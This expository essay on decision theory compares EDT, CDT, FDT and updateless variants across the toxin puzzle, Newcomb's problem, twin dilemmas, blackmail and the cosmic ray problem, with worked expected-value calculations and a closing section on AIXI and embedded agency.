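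Mistakes by the scanner also create a problem for Gauthier's rule. Suppose the scanner wrongly reads "no" and Nora can check her bank account before noon. If she then drinks, she will be 1,000 worse off than if she had never formed the intention, so the rule no longer requires her to drink. Because she knows this in advance, the only intention she can sincerely form is to drink *if the money has arrived*.

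This is enough only if the scanner counts a conditional intention as an intention to drink. With 90% accuracy, the conditional intention is then worth 0.9 × 9,000 = 8,100, slightly more than the 8,000 for an unconditional one. If the scanner doesn't count it, Nora gets paid only by mistake, and the conditional intention is worth 0.1 × 9,000 = 900, less than the 1,000 she would get by not intending to drink at all.

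Gauthier discusses a similar problem with assurances that can turn out badly by chance. He proposes judging a whole policy of making and keeping commitments instead of each commitment separately. Nora could then drink even after a wrong reading, as long as the policy as a whole had left her better off than she would have been without it.

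## Newcomb's problem: a predictor that reads the chooser

The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks Nora to decide early and pays her if the scanner finds that she has. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969, also involves an early reading, but no request to decide early. A predictor forecasts what somebody will choose and sets out money accordingly, and the person may not start thinking about the choice until afterwards.

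Sam faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. He can take only the opaque box or both boxes, and he keeps the contents of whatever he takes. Earlier, the predictor examined him and forecast his choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected him to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected him to take both. It is right 99% of the time. Sam knows all of this except what the predictor forecast for him.

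*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states several conditions that most versions of the problem leave unstated. Sam has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because any thinking he did before then could have influenced the forecast. He is free to reconsider whatever he thought earlier. He cares only about the money, and he plays only once, so he has no reason to build a reputation for taking one box.

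### What each choice is worth

EDT conditions on the act. If Sam takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it, and likewise if he takes both:

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

CDT intervenes on the act, which leaves the forecast as it was. If q is Sam's probability that the million is in the box, the values are:

one box: 1,000,000q

both boxes: 1,000,000q + 1,000

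So EDT recommends one box, while CDT recommends both, whatever q is.

The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good for the two theories to disagree. If it is right with probability r for either choice, conditioning favours one box when

1,000,000r > 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000

which means r > 0.5005. This is the formula for Nora's scanner, with the $1,000 in place of the sickness. At an accuracy of 60%, EDT already values one box at 600,000 and both boxes at 401,000. Neal quotes Ahmed's view that Newcomb's problem is science fiction that no real person will ever face. He replies that a predictor could reach a modest accuracy today by using statistical patterns in the choices people make.

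The predictor's accuracy has to hold separately for people who take one box and people who take both. Neal credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with noticing that a good overall record does not guarantee this. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts "both" is right 99% of the time. But anyone who takes one box would find it empty, so EDT would recommend taking both.

If the predictor is accurate in the required sense, followers of EDT almost always leave as millionaires, while followers of CDT almost never do. Philosophers call this challenge to CDT "Why ain'cha rich?" CDT's defenders usually answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational person can do nothing about it. Spohn accepted this answer from 1976 and defended taking both boxes for many years, but he later found the answer self-pitying.

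### Two graphs that fit the same records

Sam's act cannot have caused the prediction, because the prediction came first. The prediction cannot cause his act either, because he hasn't seen it. If the two match 99% of the time, they presumably have a common cause, and Spohn compares two ideas of what it is. The variables are I for Sam's intention, D for what he takes, P for the prediction, U for his winnings and X for a more remote cause, perhaps his temperament.

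- In Eells's graph, the remote cause shapes the prediction and the intention separately: X → I → D → U and X → P → U.
- In Spohn's graph, the intention itself is the common cause: I → D → U and I → P → U.

An example with invented numbers shows how Eells reaches his answer. Suppose that half of all people have a one-box temperament and half a two-box temperament, that the predictor detects this without error, and that people's intentions match their temperaments 99% of the time. Someone who knows that he intends to take one box then assigns a probability of 0.99 to the million being there, whatever he goes on to do. Taking both boxes is worth 991,000 to him and taking one is worth 990,000. If he instead knows that he intends to take both, taking both is worth 11,000 and taking one is worth 10,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more in each case, so EDT recommends it, as CDT does. This is the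 tickle defence again, since the intention screens off the act from the temperament and the prediction.

Neal's conditions rule out this escape. He requires that nothing Sam knows while he deliberates, including any leaning he notices in himself, may change the probability that the forecast is correct given his choice. In Eells's graph, a person who knows that he intends to take one box expects the forecast to be right with probability 0.99 if he takes one box and 0.01 if he takes both. Someone who knows his own intention in this way is therefore not facing Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it.

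Spohn's graph has the same shape as his graph of the toxin puzzle, with the prediction replacing the scanner's reading. Intending to take one box is worth 990,000 and intending to take both is worth 11,000, so Spohn argues that a follower of CDT should form the intention to take one box and then take it.

With these numbers, records of past games would look the same under either graph. The graphs differ about what would happen if somebody changed Sam's intention without changing his temperament:

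| What somebody sets from outside | Eells's graph | Spohn's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Intention to take both | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Act of taking one box | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Act of taking both | 501,000 | 501,000 |

The dispute is therefore partly about how the predictor works. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the question measurable by adding a node for the decision theory a person follows. The predictor might rely on age, sex and education, which would stay the same if the person changed theories, or on eye movements, body language and brain activity, which could change with the theory.

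Sjölander then takes the viewpoint of a policymaker who can teach everybody the same theory and wants them to end up with as much money as possible. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching people CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a "both boxes" forecast. Provided that people trained in EDT take one box and people trained in CDT take both, EDT does better when

Δ > 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

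If the forecast depends entirely on the theory, Δ is 1 and EDT does much better. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, Δ is 0 and CDT does better by 1,000. Such a predictor could still have an excellent record, because these traits might predict well which theory people now follow. Teaching people EDT would then lead more of them to take one box, but it would not put the million in more boxes.

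This is a fair way to compare lessons that people receive before they meet the predictor. But it doesn't refute someone who agrees that EDT is the better upbringing and replies that the boxes are already full or empty. That person can wish they had been a one-boxer and still take both boxes.

### Decided all along?

Spohn's graph applies to Sam only if he forms his intention before the predictor examines him. But Sam, unlike Nora, might not hear about the choice until he is standing in front of the boxes.

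Spohn replies that Sam may have been committed to taking one box all along, and that he discovers this commitment by deliberating. Spohn compares the commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without having considered it. On this view, the predictor notices Sam's consistent rationality and bases the prediction on it. Spohn admits that the idea sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

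Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach quite a different conclusion. Spohn's own history supports this. A predictor that examined him in the late 1970s would have found a convinced two-boxer, yet he changed his mind after thinking more about the problem. The comparison with polar bears works for questions that need hardly any thought, but Newcomb's problem has divided people who have thought about it for decades.

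Sam's way of reasoning about the problem could exist before anyone puts it to him. A predictor that knew how he weighs arguments might forecast his choice even if he had no intention yet. A policy node represents this way of reasoning better than an intention node does, because a policy covers situations he has never considered.

### Three places to put the choice

To compare Sam's options by intervening, one has to decide which node he controls. It could be his act, his physical workings (the brain or circuitry that connects what he senses to what he does), or the output of the algorithm that those workings carry out. This output is an abstract fact, like the answer to a sum, which two calculators can produce without any contact.

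Sam takes both boxes if he treats the act as the node he controls, but only one if he treats his workings as that node, because they cause both the act and, through the predictor's scan, the forecast. He also takes one box if he treats the algorithm's output as the node, provided that the predictor made its forecast by computing the same algorithm.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a reason to model what produces an act as well as the act itself. An accurate model of a machine would not represent its act as a single basic item, because the act arises from many transistors. In their example, a machine might overheat, and some acts take more computation than others. The computation behind an act then has its own effects, which a graph that starts at the act could leave out.

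But it is hard to see how Sam can choose his own workings. The predictor scanned them before he began to deliberate, so their state at that time is as much in the past as the forecast. Asking which workings would have paid best is useful to an engineer who has yet to build the chooser, but Sam's workings are already in place. A defender could say that Sam's choice only shows him what his workings are and doesn't alter them. But then Sam is using his choice as evidence, as EDT does, and doesn't need the intervention.

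Defenders of this approach can object to CDT in turn. If the predictor is perfect, Sam cannot have the workings of a one-boxer and take both boxes. When he intervenes on the act alone, he considers a case that the setup rules out.

The choice between the workings and the algorithm's output matters when Sam meets a similar agent that cannot scan him. The standard example is the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, they each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both players are copies of the same deterministic program and know it.

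If p is the probability that the twin cooperates, CDT calculates:

cooperate: 2p

defect: 2p + 1

CDT recommends defecting, so two players who follow it get 1 each. Conditioning on the act gives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, because the twin always does the same thing. Soares and Fallenstein add that the twin need not be an exact copy. If it matches the player 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. With these payoffs, conditioning favours cooperation when the twin matches the player more than 75% of the time, a much stricter requirement than in Newcomb's problem.

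No physical arrow runs from one twin's workings to the other's act, so an agent that imagines choosing its workings still defects. An agent that imagines choosing its algorithm's output cooperates, because the twin computes the same output:

| What the agent treats as its choice | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | Both boxes | Defect |
| Its physical workings | One box | Defect |
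| Its algorithm's output | One box | Cooperate |

Functional decision theory (FDT) turns the last row into a general rule. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares describe agents that ask which output of their decision function would lead to the best outcome. Everything that computes this function would give the same output, for logical rather than causal reasons. Levinstein and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

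*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) models both predictors and twins as "dependants", whose policies are functions of the agent's own policy. For an exact twin, the function returns the agent's policy unchanged. For Sam's predictor, one suitable function maps a probability x of taking one box to a probability 0.01 + 0.98x of forecasting one box.

Critics of FDT can question whether the arrow should run from the algorithm to the act. One might define Sam's algorithm as a summary of what his brain would do with various inputs. His brain would then determine the algorithm's output, so it would be backwards to treat the output as controlling the brain. A machine with a faulty chip may also fail to carry out the algorithm it was built to run.

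Neal shows that taking one box doesn't always require an arrow of this kind. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate a person's thoughts. On the functionalist view, consciousness depends on how a mind works, not what it is made of, so the simulation would be conscious too. Sam then can't tell whether he is the real person or the simulation, and if he is the simulation, his choice physically determines what goes into the box.

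The arithmetic needs one assumption, that Sam wants the real Sam to have the money even if he himself is the simulation. If s is his probability of being the simulation, CDT recommends one box when

1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s)

which holds for any s above 1/1,001. Neal concludes that CDT is right in every version of the problem. It recommends one box against a predictor that simulates thoughts and both boxes against the cruder predictors that people could build now. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, on the usual assumptions about what the players want, he agrees with CDT that they should defect.

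### When the chooser can see the prediction

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. Sam can therefore see whether the million is there before he chooses.

Suppose the predictor still fills the box if and only if it expects Sam to take one box. The graph needs an arrow D → P because the prediction depends on his act, and an arrow P → D because he sees the result before he acts. These arrows form a cycle, like the one that arises when a patient hears a forecast before acting, so the graph is no longer a Bayesian network. Calculating the probability of the prediction would require the probability of the act, and vice versa.

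If Sam is contrary, taking both boxes when he sees the million and only one when he doesn't, the predictor can't be right 99% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this difficulty is not essentially about causes, since even the statistical claim that forecasts match acts in 99% of cases is false for a contrary chooser. One earlier proposal avoids the problem by forbidding agents to follow such policies.

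In their own version, Sam can follow any policy, but the predictor now fills the box if and only if it expects him to take one box *on seeing that the box is full*. It therefore has to predict only one entry in his policy, D̃, and the arrows become D̃ → P → D and D̃ → D, without a cycle. The predictor can read that entry with any degree of accuracy, however Sam responds to what is in the box.

Sam has four deterministic policies. With a 99% accurate reading of his response to a full box, their average winnings are:

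| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | 990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | 10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 11,000 |

The contrary policy, in the third row, no longer causes a contradiction. The predictor usually leaves the box empty, and Sam usually takes only that box and gets nothing. The predictor ignores how he would respond to an empty box, so that response affects whether he collects the $1,000 but not whether the million is there.

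Now suppose that Sam sees the million. Taking one box brings 1,000,000 and taking both brings 1,001,000, so CDT recommends both. EDT agrees, because his choice gives him no evidence about a box whose contents he can already see. Under either theory, Sam therefore follows the policy in the bottom row and wins 11,000 on average. If he could bind himself in advance to take one box on seeing the million, he would, because this would raise his average to 990,010.

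An agent could get the same result without binding itself, by doing what it would have bound itself to do. MacDermott and colleagues call this "updatelessness" and show that it requires the agent to evaluate policies instead of acts and to stop conditioning on what it has observed. Evaluating policies alone makes no difference here. If Sam compares policies but takes it as given that the box is full, the policy of taking both still brings him 1,001,000.

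They cite Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* as one earlier proposal of this kind. Bratman's objection about the toxin applies here too, since Sam gives up $1,000 when Sam can already see the million. Updateless agents accept the loss because they judge a choice by the whole policy it belongs to, including how that policy does in cases they now know did not occur.

### Six theories in one scheme

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by how they use a mechanised causal graph, in which the policy is a node. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, the rule the predictor follows depends on Sam's policy. Sam's policy therefore plays the role that a hidden predisposition would play in an ordinary graph.

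A decision theory can condition or intervene. An "updateful" theory does so on the act, given what the agent has observed, while an "updateless" theory does so on the policy, ignoring what the agent has observed. If the theory intervenes, the graph can be physical or logical.

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how physical and logical graphs differ. Suppose that both twins' policies come from compiling the same source code. In the physical graph, the shared code is a common cause of both policies, and intervening on one twin's policy changes the compiled result in that twin only. In the logical graph, the intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, so there is an arrow from one twin's policy to the other's.

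These options give six theories:

| Theory | Operation | Graph | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act | Either | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on the act | Physical | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervene on the act | Logical | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on the policy | Either | One box | One box | Cooperate |
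| Updateless CDT | Intervene on the policy | Physical | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervene on the policy | Logical | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In one sentence of their paper, they write that CDT takes one box in the transparent version. This must be a slip, because CDT takes two boxes in both the surrounding argument and their table of verdicts.

The name FDT covers two features that the scheme separates, updatelessness and the use of a logical graph. FDT takes one box in the transparent problem because it is updateless, and updateless CDT does the same with a purely physical graph. FDT cooperates with its twin because it uses a logical graph, and updateful FDT cooperates for the same reason. The agent that imagines choosing its own workings behaves like updateless CDT in these problems, because its policy is a physical fact about it that a predictor can read but a twin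 cannot.

As far as MacDermott and colleagues knew, updateful FDT was new, though they see some similarity to Spohn's theory. They describe it informally as reversing the arrow between the policy and the act, so that choosing an act logically affects the policy behind it. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the forecast is then downstream of the act. This doesn't help in the transparent version because the agent already knows what the predictor did.

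The theories also differ on blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein describe a trading program that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million in just two cases: if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't. The message explains all this.

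Once the message has arrived, paying means that there is no scandal and a loss of 100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of 150 million. EDT therefore pays. CDT refuses, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. The average losses under each policy, in millions, are:

always pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

always refuse: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

An agent following updateless EDT compares these two figures and refuses. Later writers call problems of this type XOR blackmail. According to MacDermott and colleagues, updateful FDT and EDT also disagree in these problems, even though they agree in all three columns of the table.

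Soares and Fallenstein give a matching case against CDT. Another researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the program at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. The virus would also harm the researcher, who therefore releases it only if the program is almost certain to pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays because $100 million is less than $150 million, which gives the researcher a reason to release it. The researcher would not release it against an agent with a policy of refusing.

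### Finding out what a logical intervention would do

FDT has a practical disadvantage compared with its rivals. EDT can still use records, and CDT can use a randomised trial provided the predictor cannot foresee which acts the experimenter assigns. Updateless CDT needs an experimenter to assign policies at random, for instance by installing different decision rules in a group of robots before the predictor examines them.

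MacDermott and colleagues know of no such experiment for FDT. We can often imagine how the world would look if every copy of a program compiled differently, but nobody has defined the idea precisely enough to measure it. They conclude that FDT agents have no known way, even in principle, to learn what they need to know.

For exact copies, an experimenter could get close by rewriting the source code before anybody copies it. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if an engineer can alter one twin's code after the copying, that twin does better if it defects, but if the engineer is writing the code that both will run, that code should cooperate. Two agents that are merely similar have no shared code to rewrite, and an experiment on them would first need a rule for deciding how much of one agent's algorithm the other runs. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full version of FDT needs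 a theory of algorithmic similarity and of logical counterfactuals.

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if some fact of logic or mathematics were different. If Sam's algorithm takes one box, that is a mathematical fact, like 7 + 5 = 12, so "if it took both" describes an impossibility. Conditionals with impossible assumptions are called counterpossibles, and FDT cannot compare options without an account of which ones are true. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* focuses on the lack of such an account.

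*Operationalizing FDT*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, tries to specify what an agent would calculate. It uses Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a reliable predictor rescues a stranded traveller only if it expects the traveller to pay after reaching town. Rescue is worth 1,000 and payment costs 1, so an algorithm that pays gets 999 and one that doesn't gets 0. The difficulty is that the traveller decides whether to pay when already in town, where paying gains nothing.

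In the logical graph, being in town is downstream of whether the algorithm pays, so a logical do-operation has to deal with a downstream variable that the traveller has already observed. This never happens with an ordinary do-operation, because effects come later than acts. According to the essay, the logical operation has to discard the observation. The traveller must "forget" being in town and work out the consequences of each output afresh, and will then pay.

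The essay also suggests how to find the logical arrows. Causal graphs encode which variables become independent once others are known, and logical facts may show similar patterns for a reasoner who has not yet worked them out. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, so one could look for these patterns in its beliefs from before it computed the answers. Another proposal is to measure how much the arguments for two facts have in common, which would work even for facts the agent already knows.

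These proposals would replace intuition with calculation in drawing the graph, but the essay concedes that its best formulation of FDT still relies on intuition at one step. Patterns of independence also don't always determine which way an arrow points, as the two graphs of Sam's temperament and intention show. A graph derived from an agent's beliefs is not an outside check on those beliefs, so the proposals do not provide the experiment that MacDermott and colleagues could not find.

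MacDermott and colleagues suggest using updateless EDT as a substitute. It agrees with FDT in all three problems in the table and needs only statistics about which policies agents follow and how well they do. The two seem to differ mainly in cases such as the smoking lesion, where having a policy of smoking could itself be evidence of the lesion. Even these statistics may be hard to collect, because a single choice shows only how an agent responds to one observation, not its whole policy.

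## The cosmic ray problem: an action changed by accident

Nora and Sam always do what they have decided to do, but real people and machines are less reliable. A hand can slip, or a stray particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and the agent then does something it never decided to do. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use an accident of this kind in *Functional Decision Theory* to argue that EDT compares options in the wrong way.

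In the cosmic ray problem, an agent called Eve can take either $1 or $100. With a tiny probability, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns this has happened, she has to go to hospital for a $1,000 check-up.

She should obviously take the $100. But if she already expects to take the $1, EDT can recommend that she take it.

The problem grew out of a simpler one without the ray, in which Eve is certain that she will take the $1. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* explains that in Jeffrey's version of EDT, the conditional probability P(B | A) is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of A. If taking $100 has probability zero, this quotient is zero divided by zero, so taking $100 has no score, and Eve takes the $1. Defenders of EDT reply that nobody can be completely certain of their own act, because a cosmic ray could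 always strike at the key moment. The cosmic ray problem includes this possibility, so taking $100 now has a score, but the score reflects how things stand when a ray has struck.

Soares and Fallenstein had earlier described a similar agent, which takes the best act only if a cosmic ray hits it. If it took that act, it would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

### Scoring the intention and scoring the act

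Let I be the amount Eve intends to take, R the ray, D the amount she actually takes and U her money at the end. The arrows are I → D ← R, D → U and R → U. The ray strikes with probability p, whatever she intends.

If Eve intends to take $100 and no ray strikes, she gets 100. If a ray strikes, she takes $1 and pays for the check-up, which leaves her with −999. If she intends to take $1, she gets 1 without a ray and −900 with one. The expected values are

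intending $100: 100(1 − p) − 999p = 100 − 1,099p

intending $1: (1 − p) − 900p = 1 − 901p

The difference is 99 − 198p, so intending $100 is better whenever p is below one half. Above one half, intending $1 is better, because a ray would usually turn that intention into $100.

EDT, as philosophers usually state it, conditions on the act instead. Let q be the probability Eve gives to intending $100. She can end up taking $100 in two ways, by intending it and escaping the ray, or by intending $1 and being unlucky. Therefore

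P(ray | takes $100) = (1 − q)p / [(1 − q)p + q(1 − p)]

and taking $100 scores 100 minus 1,000 times this probability. If Eve is nearly sure that she will intend $1, taking $1 is hardly any evidence of a ray, so it scores almost exactly 1. EDT then recommends $1 if taking $100 makes the probability of a ray greater than 0.099. When p and q are both small, the formula simplifies to about p/(p + q), which is greater than 0.099 if q is less than about 9.1p.

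For a ray that strikes one time in a million, the scores are:

| Probability of intending $100 | P(ray) if she takes $100 | Score of taking $100 | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −900 | $1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.50 | −400 | $1 |
| 9 in a million | 0.10 | 0 | $1 |
| 10 in a million | 0.09 | 9 | $100 |
| 100 in a million | 0.01 | 90 | $100 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.000001 | 100 | $100 |

The belief behind the top three rows is self-confirming. Because Eve doubts that she will intend to take $100, EDT recommends $1, and she then intends to take $1, as she expected. On the rare days when she does take $100, a ray has struck and she loses $900 overall, so her records will support her fear however long she keeps them.

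An Eve who expects to take $100 is equally right about herself, but she is $99 a day richer than the Eve who expects to take $1. She takes $100 every day except when a ray strikes, and her records give her reason not to take $1.

The poorer Eve misuses her beliefs. They are about what normally causes her to take $100, but she treats them as beliefs about what would happen if she decided to take it. CDT avoids this mistake by intervening on the act, which leaves the probability of a ray at p. Taking $100 is then worth 100 − 1,000p and taking $1 is worth 1 − 1,000p, whatever she expects of herself. FDT intervenes on the output of her decision algorithm, which is upstream of the ray, and gets the same figures as for the intention. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine telling followers of CDT and FDT that they only ever take $100 when a ray hits them. The followers would ignore the warning and take the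 $100, which would make the warning false.

It is harder to see how Eve could come to believe that she will take the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that, in her model of the world, she almost always takes it. If she started out undecided, following EDT would lead her to take the $100. With a one-in-a-million ray, she has to be more than 99.999% sure of intending $1 before EDT leads her to take it, and she has to be even surer if the ray is rarer. She can also avoid the problem by experimenting. If she takes $100 on purpose at least ten times for every time a ray makes her do it, most of her experience of taking $100 will be good.

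A machine could still acquire such a belief, for instance by learning from the records of an older model that always took $1. Even if the trap is rare, the argument against EDT has some force, because a good theory should recommend the $100 whatever expectations the agent has about itself.

### Self-knowledge makes it worse

In the smoking lesion, the tickle defence rescues EDT by pointing out that Ruth can feel her urge to smoke. Eve might likewise notice what she intends to do. Her scores then depend on both the intention and the act:

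| What Eve knows she intends | Score of taking $1 | Score of taking $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | −900 |
| $100 | −999 | 100 |

If Eve knows that she intends to take $1, taking $100 would mean that a cosmic ray has struck. EDT therefore recommends doing whatever she already intends. An intention to take $1 is now enough for EDT to recommend taking it, even if she was evenly undecided a minute earlier, whereas before she had to be almost certain of intending it.

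Ruth's urge screens off smoking from the lesion because the lesion acts through the urge. Eve's act is a collider because it has two separate causes, her intention and the ray, so learning her intention makes the act stronger evidence about the ray. Pearl's result about known parents doesn't help Eve because she knows only her intention.

Accurate introspection therefore helps Ruth but harms Eve. Suppose Eve faces a more common ray, with a probability of 1%, and starts out evenly undecided. Her introspection then indicates that she intends to take $1. EDT still recommends the $100 if her introspection is right 90% of the time, but it recommends the $1 once her introspection is right more than about 92% of the time.

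One remedy is to condition on Eve's intention, which gives the correct figures if the ray affects only her hand. This can fail if the ray strikes early enough to change her mind, as it can with a lesion that acts on Ruth's deliberation. The intention to take $100 may then itself be a sign of a ray, so conditioning on it brings back the original problem. Intervening on the intention avoids the problem whether the ray affects Eve's hand or her mind.

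### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, proposed a different repair in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). An option is ratifiable, in the words of *Back to ratificationism?*, if it "maximizes expected utility on the supposition that it is chosen". Jeffrey's version fixes the decision and compares the acts that might follow it. Deciding on a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

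E[U | I = a, D = a] ≥ E[U | I = a, D = b]

The formula needs separate nodes for the decision and the act. Slips must also be possible, because the right-hand side describes somebody who decides on a and then does b, and it would be undefined if that could never happen.

Jeffrey's test gives the same answer as CDT in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor reads Sam's intention, and Sam's hand occasionally slips at random. As in Eells's analysis, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more than taking one, whichever decision Sam holds fixed, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Ruth also smokes under this procedure.

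Unlike Sam's slip, which is evidence only of what his hand did, Eve's slip is also evidence of a harmful cosmic ray. If she has decided on $1, ending up with $100 would mean a ray and a score of −900, so $1 is ratifiable. If she has decided on $100, ending up with $1 would mean a ray and a score of −999, so $100 is ratifiable too. Both decisions pass Jeffrey's test, so she must choose between them by some other rule. If that rule is conditioning on the act, she faces the original problem again.

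Replacing the slip with an intervention solves this. Suppose that Eve has decided on $1 and compares the results of setting the act from outside:

E[U | I = $1, do(D = $1)] = 1 − 1,000p

E[U | I = $1, do(D = $100)] = 100 − 1,000p

Deciding on $1 now fails the test, while deciding on $100 passes. According to *Back to ratificationism?*, adding such a constraint to CDT was a popular response in the early 1980s to apparent counterexamples. The constraint makes no difference in Eve's case, since CDT already recommended $100.

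The constraint matters when choosing an option changes what the chooser believes about the others. *Back to ratificationism?* gives an example in which someone thinks a white box has an even chance of holding $1 million and a black box holds far less. They would rather open the white box, but a predictor has arranged things so that choosing it is a sign that it holds $1 and the black box holds $1,000. Opening the white box is therefore not ratifiable. If choosing the black box is a sign that the white box holds the million, opening the black box is not ratifiable either.

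*Death in Damascus* is the best-known case in which no option is ratifiable. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death announces that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. You survive only if Death goes to the other city, and you value survival at $1,000. He has already predicted your choice perfectly and cannot change his plans. Whichever city you decide on, Death will be there, so the other city looks better.

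*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes this as a problem of decision instability. One causal treatment has the agent settle into an uncertain state of mind in which both options look equally good. With x as the probability of staying, this requires

1,000(1 − x) = 1,000x − 1

so x is 0.5005. If you then choose by a mental coin toss with these odds, a toss that Death can foresee, you die every time, and just under half the time you also waste $1.

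Rabinowicz objects that stability gives an agent no reason for or against an option. He once thought it should count for something without being decisive, but he later abandoned that view. Eve's problem supports his objection. Her decision to take $1 is perfectly stable under Jeffrey's test, but its stability does not make up for the missing $99. Soares and Fallenstein also judge that attempts to repair EDT by letting the agent reconsider partway, including Jeffrey's, have been largely unsuccessful.

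### Newcomb's problem with slips

A slip can make EDT give the wrong answer even when there is no check-up to pay for. Suppose that the predictor reads Sam's *intention* with 99% accuracy, and that Sam's hand then does the opposite of what he intended one time in ten, purely by chance. Sam knows himself well and assigns a probability of only 0.0001 to intending to take one box.

If he conditions on his intention, the slips hardly matter:

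intending one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 990,100

intending both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 10,900

If he conditions on the act, he has to ask what taking one box reveals about his intention. Among 10,000 people like Sam, about one intends to take one box and 9,999 intend to take both. About 1,000 of the 9,999 take one box by mistake. So a person who takes one box almost certainly meant to take both, and the predictor has almost certainly left the opaque box empty:

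P(intended one | takes one) = 0.00009 / 0.10008 = 0.0009

P(million | takes one) = 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0009 = 0.01088

Taking one box is therefore worth about $10,881. For taking both, the same steps give a probability of 0.01001 that the million is there, so taking both is worth about $11,011, including the $1,000. An agent that follows EDT and conditions on the act now takes both boxes, even though EDT is known for taking one.

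The result depends on what Sam expects of himself:

| Probability of intending one box | Value of taking one | Value of taking both | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,881 | 11,011 | Both |
| 0.001 | 18,750 | 11,109 | One |
| 0.01 | 91,667 | 12,099 | One |
| 0.5 | 892,000 | 109,000 | One |

The switch happens at a probability of about 1 in 8,700. Below that, Sam's expectation is self-confirming, as Eve's was. He expects to take both boxes, concludes that he should, and finds the opaque box empty 99% of the time.

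Yudkowsky and Soares point out that without slips, EDT takes one box unless the agent is *completely* certain of taking both. With slips, near-certainty is enough for EDT to take both. If Sam's hand slipped half the time, his act would be random and give no evidence of his intention, so conditioning on the act would favour taking both boxes at any starting probability. Yet intending to take one box would still be worth 980,000 more than intending to take both, because the predictor reads his intention before any slip can occur.

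The result depends on what the predictor forecasts as well as how accurately it does so. If it forecast the act itself, including any slips, with 99% accuracy for each choice, conditioning on the act would again give expected payoffs of 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, regardless of what Sam expected.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators doing the same sum. A cosmic ray might garble one of them, but someone who reads 7336 on one display can still be fairly sure that the other shows it too, because 7336 is the answer a working calculator gives. A display showing 7335 would be much better evidence of a fault than of what the other calculator shows. Sam's one-box act is like 7335, since he thinks he would hardly ever produce it on purpose.

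Slips give a follower of EDT another reason to specify which variable to condition on, but they don't settle whether Sam can still choose his intention once the predictor has read it.

### A robot whose commands go astray

Eve knows about the ray in advance. An agent that has to discover such accidents from experience faces a further difficulty. Researchers have studied it using AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates those weights after each percept (an observation and a reward) and takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

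Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" because it treats itself as outside its environment. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to interfere with their brain. AIXI supplies the actions as inputs, so its model of the world predicts only the percepts.

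Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, uses an example suggested by Samuel Alexander to show what can go wrong. A robot has to clean up after a nuclear disaster. In some rooms the radiation is strong enough to flip bits in the robot's computer and make it misbehave. A robot running AIXI would never learn to avoid these rooms. It would keep going back, planning to "just behave properly" this time.

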